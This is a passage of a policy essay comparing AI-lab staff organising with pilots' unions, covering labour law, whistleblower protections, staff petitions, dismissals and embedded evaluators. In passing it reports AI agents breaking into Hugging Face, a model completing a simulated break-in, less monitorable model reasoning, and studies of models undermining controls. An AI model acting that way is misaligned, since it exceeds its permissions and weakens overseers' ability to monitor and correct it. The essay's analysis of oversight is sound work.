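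But a recognised union can still ask for more. Google could agree to a right of moral refusal in the same contract that sets holidays, and might prefer that to losing researchers. DeepMind's human resources team worries a lot about people leaving, according to the employees Steinhorn interviewed. British law is therefore similar to American law here. Both require the employer to discuss a short list of subjects, though the British list is shorter, and whether the employer discusses anything else depends on the union's strength.

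Union recognition would let AI staff do some work similar to that of a pilots' union. In Britain, a recognised union can appoint safety representatives, who get paid time to inspect the workplace and investigate accidents and hazards there. Because Parliament gave them this role to protect people at work, they would find it much easier to investigate hazards in a server room than dangers posed by an AI model.

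If Google refused to discuss military work, its staff could consider a strike, but British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v. Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

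The DeepMind staff's demand for a right of moral refusal looks a lot like Denning's suggestion. It concerns what individual employees have to do at work, so it is a better basis for a strike than a demand that Google cancel its contracts. But it is still risky, because in *Universe Tankships v. ITWF* (1982) a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by asking the employer to write the union's demand into employment contracts. Google would say that the campaigners were doing this.

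The campaigners hope that UK staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their method. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry worry more about human extinction than about military contracts. If so, the Americans would face an even harder version of the same problem, because a right to refuse work is easier to apply to military projects, which particular people work on, than to extinction risk.

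### What staff can report

Staff may still be able to report safety concerns even if their company won't bargain over them and they can't safely refuse the work. US airline employees have had a strong whistleblower law, AIR21, since 2000, and Captain Luder won his case against Continental under it. The table compares AIR21 with the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025.

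| | AIR21 | California SB 53 | Federal AI bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of FAA rules or other federal law on air safety | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, or a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI |
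| To whom | The employer or the federal government | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act on the report | Managers, federal authorities or Congress |
| What they can win | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

AIR21 works well because aviation has so many rules that a pilot can connect almost any serious hazard with one, as Luder did with turbulence. An AI engineer has far fewer rules to cite, so a law that protected only reports of rule-breaking would not protect her in most of the cases that matter. SB 53 and the federal bill deal with this by also protecting reports of danger.

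California's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, is very high. The evaluator who saw a model complete most of a simulated break-in might reasonably fear something worse, but would struggle to show a "specific and substantial" danger on that scale. These rules do cover her job, but they might not cover an engineer who trains models and happens to notice the same thing. Other California law protects employees who report a breach of the law.

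SB 53 also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company and to update them monthly on the report. That could work well for an engineer who mainly wants a problem fixed. None of the three measures protects someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If an engineer reasonably believed that Anthropic had misled investors about how well it controlled its models, she could report that to the financial regulator. This protects the public only indirectly, because the law covers what shareholders were told.

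### DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from DeepMind over its growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She said her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He pointed out that it made no exception for whistleblowing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

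Current staff checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging system. One of them defended the right to speak out in an interview with the Washington Post, saying that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

Google gave way in stages. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Four days later a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism by former staff. Existing contracts did not change, though Steinhorn reported in December that the company was looking to amend them.

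OpenAI's old exit terms were harsher than DeepMind's in one way, because they put vested equity at risk. They also forbade former employees to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes. But OpenAI's staff were given those terms when they left and could refuse to sign, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. DeepMind's researchers had accepted theirs while they still worked there, when few people expect to become critics.

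The clause could not have stopped every warning, because section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term so far as it prevents a "protected disclosure". That includes information showing that the health or safety of anyone, in any country, is likely to be endangered, even if the employer has broken no rule. In that respect British law is broader than AIR21, and it has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 victims.

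The word "likely" may exclude some serious dangers, however. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2004), a case about suspected breaches of the law, an appeal tribunal interpreted the word as "more probable than not". If other judges applied that reading to dangers, the law might not protect a researcher who disclosed what they thought was a 1 in 10 chance of a model causing a catastrophe, even though nobody would accept that risk of a crash when flying.

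Opinions get less protection than information. An engineer who reveals that a targeting system has no human check may be making a protected disclosure. If she says only that Google should not work for armies, she is criticising the company, and the clause could still apply to her. British law also sets stricter conditions for telling a journalist than for telling the employer or a regulator. Most people can't be sure in advance whether the law will protect what they say, so a clause that a court might refuse to enforce can still keep them quiet. Kirsch says he raised the wording in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed. Google began to give way only after he and Liguori made it public.

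## What AI staff have achieved collectively so far

The dispute over DeepMind's ban on criticism concerned one contract clause, but AI staff have been pressing their employers on larger questions since 2018, with mixed results. The table leaves out the November 2023 letter that helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI and the union drive at Google DeepMind. Its last column shows which function of a pilots' union each action came closest to serving.

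| Action | What staff wanted | How many took part | What the company did | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | Google to drop a Pentagon contract and never build weapons technology | About 4,000 signed a letter; about a dozen resigned | Let the contract lapse and ruled out AI weapons | Public challenge; some refusals of work |
| Sit-ins over an Israeli contract, 2024 | Google to cancel it | Dozens | Kept the contract and fired about 50 people | Public challenge |
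| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | Freedom to report risks without punishment | 13 | OpenAI pointed to its existing hotline | Protected reporting |
| Letters on Pentagon use, 2026 | Limits on surveillance and autonomous killing; no classified work | About 1,100, then more than 600 | Google and OpenAI signed deals anyway | Public challenge |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government help to develop ways of slowing AI | Nearly 1,400, including executives | Several leaders signed too | Advising rule-makers |
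| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | More caution across the industry | One, with public support from colleagues | Chief executives endorsed a slower pace | Public challenge |
| Pressure over OpenAI's politics, 2026 | Support for regulation | Unknown | Backed two state bills; its president cancelled a donation | Advising rule-makers, through the employer |

### Google and the military

Project Maven used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In June 2018, about two months after the staff letter became public, Google told employees that it would not renew the contract. That month, unnamed employees told Bloomberg that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win military work, and that Google had postponed the feature.

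Staff probably did change Google's mind, since its managers had sought the contract and wanted more like it. But the Pentagon continued the project. Lovely notes that Palantir, a software company, took over the work, and that Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's models in classified settings. By 2026 Maven could manage every step from choosing a target to attacking it, and it let 20 people do targeting work that had once needed 2,000, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*.

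The protest kept Google's engineers out of Maven, but the project continued. After Captain Luder refused to fly, a replacement captain would have had to deal with the same logbook entry under the same rules, whereas no rule required Palantir to answer the Google engineers' objections before it took the contract.

The protests of April 2024 went much worse. Google employees occupied offices in New York and California over a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more the following week, so some accounts give 28 dismissals and others, including Lovely's, give 50. Google said those it fired had disrupted their colleagues' work. Occupying an office gives an employer a better excuse to fire people than signing a letter does, and a few dozen protesters are much easier to fire than 4,000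 signatories.

Large staff petitions did not succeed in 2026, however. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against using their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Both companies nevertheless agreed to make their models available to the Pentagon for "any lawful use".

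Anthropic did refuse such terms. Its leaders made that decision, although Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal. The Trump administration responded to the refusal by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shows what Google might have risked by doing what its staff asked.

Other workers have taken the same demand to Congress. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, several tech workers' groups and unions called on it to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and to stop the government from buying personal data from brokers. A law would avoid the weakness of the Maven victory because it would bind Palantir as well as Google.

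### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about their freedom to discuss risks. According to VentureBeat, they asked companies to do four things: stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risks; create a verifiable, anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations; support open criticism; and not punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

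The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The company replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. Outsiders need details to judge such a charge, but the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving any.

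OpenAI had already begun dropping its ban on criticism before the letter appeared. California's SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous channel inside the company, which meets part of the second demand. The signatories may have helped make the case for that law, but they did not get a signed agreement with their employers or a seat on a committee that reads the reports, both of which ALPA has at many airlines.

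### Asking for a slower pace

The Pacing the Frontier statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

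Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). In September Jasmine Wang, who then worked on OpenAI's safety team, put the total at 1,386 signatories and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier AI companies (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Her estimate implies a combined workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The percentage is probably a little high because some signatories work at other companies, such as Microsoft.

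Staff who sign a statement with their chief executive are cooperating with management rather than challenging it, like ALPA when it co-chaired the fatigue committee with an airline representative. Lawmakers may find a joint request persuasive, but it is little evidence of how much power staff have.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one colleague wrote in a group chat that Coxon had merely taken the chat public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out, and some staff urged executives to pause.

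That week Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower improvement in AI models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him.

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation gave Amodei and Altman a reason to speak publicly, but it probably affected when they spoke more than what they believed. Amodei had signed the July statement and had argued for regulation the year before, and Altman had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". Coxon had himself been reacting to an outside investigation. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach had shocked him, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

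The companies also had reasons to do less than they said they would. The Irish Times reported that both were planning to sell shares to the public, that they feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and that Chinese rivals had produced competitive models.

More outside scrutiny followed. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though it told employees not to share some categories of information, including the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could publish. Staff and METR had both pressed for such access, and Amodei had also committed Anthropic to it in his essay, so it is hard to say whose pressure mattered most.

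### Who changed OpenAI's politics?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Their objections may well have influenced his decision, since he had already planned the donation. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and some of its staff say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers.

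But much of the evidence about the staff's role comes from people Curi doesn't name. The researchers and employees who claim credit have an obvious interest in doing so. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration also said the staff had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, but may have wanted somebody to blame for the company's change of position.

Unnamed sources close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives had adapted to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after the safety incidents. Brockman could have dropped his donation for similar reasons, since donors gain little from a political group that has become an embarrassment.

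An OpenAI investor, also unnamed, told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, staff can influence a company without a petition, because executives change policy before anyone resigns. That influence would be nearly impossible to measure from outside.

Disputes in which executives opposed what staff wanted are a fairer test of staff influence. Staff won the dispute over Maven, and perhaps the one over Brockman's money, but lost those over Israel and the Pentagon. Pacing the Frontier can't serve as a test because several executives wanted the same thing as staff.

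### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". They were Wang, a programme manager, and the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Korbak as METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation.

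All three had criticised the industry in public. In September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

The dispute began on 1 September, when the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Balesni had been arguing inside the company against such designs, because people can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's security staff suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, was the source of the leak.

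They questioned the three employees and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some messages exchanged with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had been set to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal on model design with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but never gave details or put this in writing. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

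OpenAI disputes their explanation. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach beyond anything the employees had described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman later said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

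Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the accusations "now seem to be false". He thinks OpenAI was probably angry about the leak and fired some people close to it to make a point. He gives no source for this. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, which somewhat supports the three employees. But even if he wasn't the source, they could have broken a rule about what they sent him. OpenAI hasn't publicly proved its charge, nor has Alexander disproved it.

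Balesni seemed unsure of the motive. Part of him hoped that a bad investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep were to blame, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

A union would have helped the employees whichever side is right. Under *NLRB v. Weingarten* (1975), members of a recognised union can insist on a representative at an interview they reasonably believe could lead to discipline. The National Labor Relations Board decided in 2004 that employees without a union do not have this right. A contract that required good cause for dismissal would also have let an arbitrator examine OpenAI's evidence, privately if necessary, as ALPA's arbitrators did for Captain Simonds.

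The dismissals could make outside investigations harder. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three called for continued access for outside auditors and clear rules on how staff may work with them. They also asked the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with these recommendations. Korbak had done some of the work that ALPA's representatives do after a crash, but he did it for his employer and had no separate standing when the company stopped trusting him.

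### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Since September, AI staff have had an organisation that works across companies. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Mishkin encouraged people considering resigning to think about how they could use their leverage by staying.

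Alexander says the Coalition already supports employees who want to organise and is exploring other forms of organisation. It doesn't bargain on anyone's behalf. Neither account gives its membership or budget, and no company is reported to have changed a decision because of it. It could still be useful, since staff have mostly organised through encrypted chats, private dinners and successive petitions. An organisation that lasts between crises can keep a record of what executives promise and follow up months later.

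### Leverage by scarcity

Few people can improve the most advanced models. The venture capitalist writing for Brookings reports being told that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build one, though the number had since grown. The venture capitalist thinks losing staff could be fatal to an AI company, whereas most technology companies can choose from thousands of candidates for nearly any role.

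A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the bargaining power this scarcity can give researchers. Suppose 50 researchers threaten to leave, losing them would delay the next model by two months, and each month of delay costs $500 million. If managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the researchers mean it, the expected loss is 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million. Managers who cared only about money would accept any demand that would cost the company less than that.

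Managers would readily cancel a $25 million donation, but they would not delay a launch by three months, which would cost $1.5 billion. To win that delay, the researchers would need to threaten action that would set the company back at least three months, and managers would have to fully believe the threat. If managers still thought the researchers only 30 per cent likely to act, the threatened setback would have to be at least ten months.

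The successes so far fit this pattern fairly well. Maven was a small contract for Google, and supporting a state bill is a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than delaying a model. The same calculation helps explain why safety researchers may have less leverage than their scarcity suggests. A company might take years to replace their expertise, but if their departure doesn't delay the next model, managers may not notice the loss until something goes wrong.

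The leverage that staff get from being scarce has other limits. The Brookings author concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control the enormous budgets for training models. Some people have resigned over their lack of influence, and the author expects others, often with similar ideas, to replace them.

### What automation would change

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and had a reason to report rapid progress, as it was preparing to sell shares. People still supervised the work, and the 26 per cent figure does not mean that Claude had replaced a quarter of the researchers.

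Automation would nevertheless weaken the researchers' threat if AI systems could continue the work without them. If AI systems cut the delay in the calculation above from two months to one week, the threat would be worth only about $35 million. That might still be enough for Maven's critics to stop one small contract, but it would no longer worry a company much.

For a while, though, a researcher who directs AI systems doing the work of ten people may be harder to lose than before, provided that they still can't do it without her. Nobody knows how long this will last. In May, Lovely did not expect AI research to be fully automated by the end of the year. Alexander thinks that automation could start making researchers obsolete in 2027, and he urges them to organise soon.

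Pilots are better protected than AI staff from being replaced by software. Autopilots already fly most of a typical airline flight, but section 121.385 of the federal aviation regulations requires at least two pilots on board. An airline can't replace a striking crew with software, however capable, without first persuading the FAA to change the rule, and ALPA could oppose the change. None of the American laws on frontier AI sets a minimum number of people for a training run.

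## Which institutions would have to exist first

Pilots founded ALPA in 1931, before most of the institutions that now support its safety work existed. If a union needed all of them to improve safety, we would expect ALPA to have achieved very little on safety in its first few decades.

### How aviation's institutions came about

| Year | Institution | ALPA's part in creating it |
|---|---|---|
| 1926–27 | Federal pilot licences, under the Air Commerce Act of May 1926; the first pilot received one in April 1927 | None, because ALPA did not exist yet |
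| 1931 | ALPA | |
| 1938 | Air Safety Board, an independent accident investigator | Campaigned for it, and an ALPA vice-president took one of its three seats |
| 1967 | National Transportation Safety Board | Probably small; Congress created the board along with a new Department of Transportation |
| 1976 | NASA's reporting system | Advised on how to run it |
| 1990s | Joint reporting programmes at airlines, with general FAA guidance in 1997 | Signed the agreements at airlines where it represented the pilots |

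Of the institutions behind the union's safety role in aviation, only pilot licensing and the regulator existed before the union did. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) worked for seven years without an independent accident investigator and for 45 years without NASA's safety reporting system.

ALPA also began without a law that made airlines bargain. In February 1932 the owner of Century Air Lines, a small carrier based in Chicago, cut his pilots' pay and replaced those who refused the new terms. ALPA couldn't stop him, so it took its case to Congress. When the largest airlines planned a new pay system the next year, ALPA threatened a national strike. The National Labor Board, a temporary federal body, took up the dispute and in May 1934 limited pilots to 85 hours of flying a month. Congress then wrote that decision into the 1938 act that created the Air Safety Board. The dispute over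 pay and hours had led to a federal rule that also kept some tired crews from flying.

ALPA deserves only part of the credit for the Air Safety Board. A 1935 airliner crash in Missouri killed a US senator, Bronson Cutting, which gave his colleagues their own reason to look into how the government investigated accidents. President Roosevelt abolished the board in 1940 despite the union's protests, and for most of the next 27 years the agency that investigated crashes also wrote safety rules.

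Some of the later institutions depended on a union already existing. A joint reporting programme usually requires someone to sign on behalf of staff, and the NTSB can give pilots party status only through an organisation that represents them. If AI staff waited for all the institutions to exist before organising, they would have no organisation to fill the places reserved for them.

The history of pilots' unions fits the claim that a union needs some public authority to appeal to, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that all the institutions must come first. Pilots in 1931 had a regulator with binding rules and a public that could see the crashes. AI staff have some new laws to cite, but those laws mostly enforce what companies have promised, and many failures aren't visible outside the company.

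### What a staff body could start doing now

The table takes the five safety functions of a pilots' union one at a time.

| Function | What pilots rely on | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing | Could a staff body begin without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising rule-makers | FAA committees, and the FAA's duty to answer comments | New York's DIGIT, the EU's AI Office, legislatures | A seat for staff | Yes |
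| Joining investigations | The NTSB and party status | Outside evaluators whom the company invites | An investigator with legal powers that admits staff as a party | Only if the company agrees |
| Supporting protected reporting | NASA's system and joint committees at airlines | Anonymous channels inside companies, which California requires | An independent recipient, and a staff member among those who read the reports | Partly, by arranging legal advice |
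| Backing refusals of unsafe work | The captain's authority, FAA limits, a union contract and arbitration | The researchers' scarcity | An agreed standard of unsafe work, and protection from dismissal | Partly, with money and publicity |
| Contesting the employer in public | A contract that requires good cause for dismissal | Open letters and resignations | Protection for staff who criticise the product | Yes, but members risk their jobs |

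A new staff body could do the most in functions that only require it to speak. Joining an investigation is the hardest function to begin, because someone with authority has to let the body take part. But it could prepare by choosing engineers in advance and training them to preserve evidence, so that it could send them within hours of an incident, as ALPA does.

### Powers that need no licence

Pilots' power to stop a flight depends on their certificates, but workers in other industries have formal safety powers without a licence. In Britain, the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977, which took effect in October 1978, give powers to safety representatives whom a recognised union, rather than the employer, appoints. Representatives can generally inspect the workplace every three months and see safety documents that the law requires the employer to keep. If two of them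 ask for a safety committee, the employer must set one up.

Safety representatives act for employees, so the unions at Google DeepMind would have trouble using these powers on a model. But the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already makes employers responsible for dangers that their work creates for the public. Parliament could extend the representatives' job to those dangers and let them see safety test results, though they still couldn't stop a release. In Australia, representatives with the right training can direct colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk. A similar law for AI would have to cover risks to other people as well.

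Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, even if they have no union. The company needs the council's agreement on certain subjects, including technology that monitors employees, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The company must also consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without that consultation is void. A council at OpenAI could have demanded the reasons for dismissing the three safety researchers before they lost their jobs, though it might not have been able to prevent the dismissals.

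A German works council cannot veto what the company sells, and it may not call a strike. To give it a say over AI safety, Germany would have to add the testing and release of dangerous models to the subjects that need the council's agreement. That would help only staff in Germany, and frontier AI companies do most of their research elsewhere.

In the United States, a company that set up its own works council could break the law. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or fund an organisation that deals with them over working conditions, in order to prevent fake unions. A council that discussed only model safety would probably be legal, because a court is unlikely to count that as a working condition. If the council also raised evaluators' deadlines or workload, the company's funding would become a legal problem. Congress could make an exception for elected safety councils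 whose members the company can't choose or remove.

A professional body that admitted staff from every company would need no new law to start. Kate Andrias, a Columbia law professor, points out in the Deccan Herald that under US law employers have to bargain only with their own employees, while workers in much of Western Europe can bargain across a sector. A professional body wouldn't bargain, but it could publish standards for testing, advise members privately and nominate experts to investigations.

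A professional society's weakness is that it can't protect anybody's job. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train controls. Later that year a train failed to stop at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track. The engineers sued, and the IEEE, their professional society, filed a brief arguing that engineers have a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled but didn't get their jobs back.

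Most of what members of a professional body for AI staff wanted to discuss would be confidential. Legislators could solve this by making it lawful for staff to report safety concerns to the body, as Britain does with certain regulators. The body would then need secure systems and strict confidentiality rules, since employees of rival companies would be running it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

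Outside evaluators have gained access to AI companies much faster than any staff body has gained standing in one. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.

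Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

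Control over publication was also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can remove only information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say whether it thinks the removals were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio,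 still need the company's approval to publish.

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, from a project begun before the September pledge. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Employees could have reached the same view, but publishing it would have been much harder for them.

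OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives less access. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

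Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim. thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule guards against rumours, but it also means that an engineer who had seen the alert of 27 June couldn't get her account to the public through Apollo on her word alone.

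### Rivals or partners?

Executives could refuse a staff union on the grounds that independent evaluators already check the company's safety work, own no shares in it and aren't seeking higher pay. They would be partly right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, whereas a union of Anthropic's staff would represent some of the people who benefit most from the company. METR, an independent evaluator, is probably a better choice than a union for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

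Six evaluators can't watch what about 5,300 employees do. They depend on employees to tell them which test went wrong or which alert a manager ignored, and those employees need to know that they won't lose their jobs for it. Evaluators also can't represent an engineer at a disciplinary interview or bargain for her right to refuse a task.

Evaluators' position is also insecure while companies choose them. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay for their work. US bank supervisors are more secure because they work for public agencies and banks can't refuse to admit them. Even that doesn't guarantee independence. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

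A staff body and an independent evaluator could make good partners if any employee could speak to the evaluator privately, without the company's permission, and the company couldn't punish her for it. The evaluator might then confirm her account in the logs, so its report could cite them without mentioning her. In return, organised staff could demand independent evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date, as Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten. They could also object publicly if the company replaced a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

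### Organise now, or build the institutions first?

Alexander says AI staff should act soon because they may never have this much leverage again. DeepMind employees gave Steinhorn a similar reason for forming a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which makes the worry about losing leverage more credible. But according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of the report, METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, so the best researchers still seem to have leverage.

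The opposing argument is that if a body has no standing, protected channel or investigator, its members can only make threats or resign. Threats put the organisers at risk, and resignations remove the people who noticed the problem. Moving too early can also delay recognition. In Britain, for example, a union that loses a recognition ballot normally can't apply again for the same group of workers for three years. If Alexander is right about automation, the staff could have lost their leverage by then.

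Both arguments can be true, since one is about when to form a body and the other is about what it could do at first. They conflict only if organising early makes the institutions less likely to appear, which might happen if companies responded by sharing less with staff and evaluators. ALPA's history suggests the opposite, since the union's early threats brought in a federal board and then helped to produce a law. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on scarcity, because unemployed pilots were plentiful during the Depression and ALPA won mainly by getting the government involved.

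Staff who expect their leverage to fade should use it to win changes that will outlast it. Suppose they could force a company either to delay one model by 12 weeks or to accept a rule that adds three weeks of testing to every model. At four models a year, the rule would add 12 weeks of testing every year. The company could abandon the rule once its staff lost their leverage, unless the rule had become law. So the best use of that leverage may be to get employers to support legislation.

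Staff can start organising without calling a recognition ballot. A small group can hire a lawyer, keep records and agree on a few demands. Alexander's contacts recommend Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to tech workers who are considering whistleblowing or resigning.

### An order of construction

The steps below put first what staff can do alone and last what needs the most agreement about safety.

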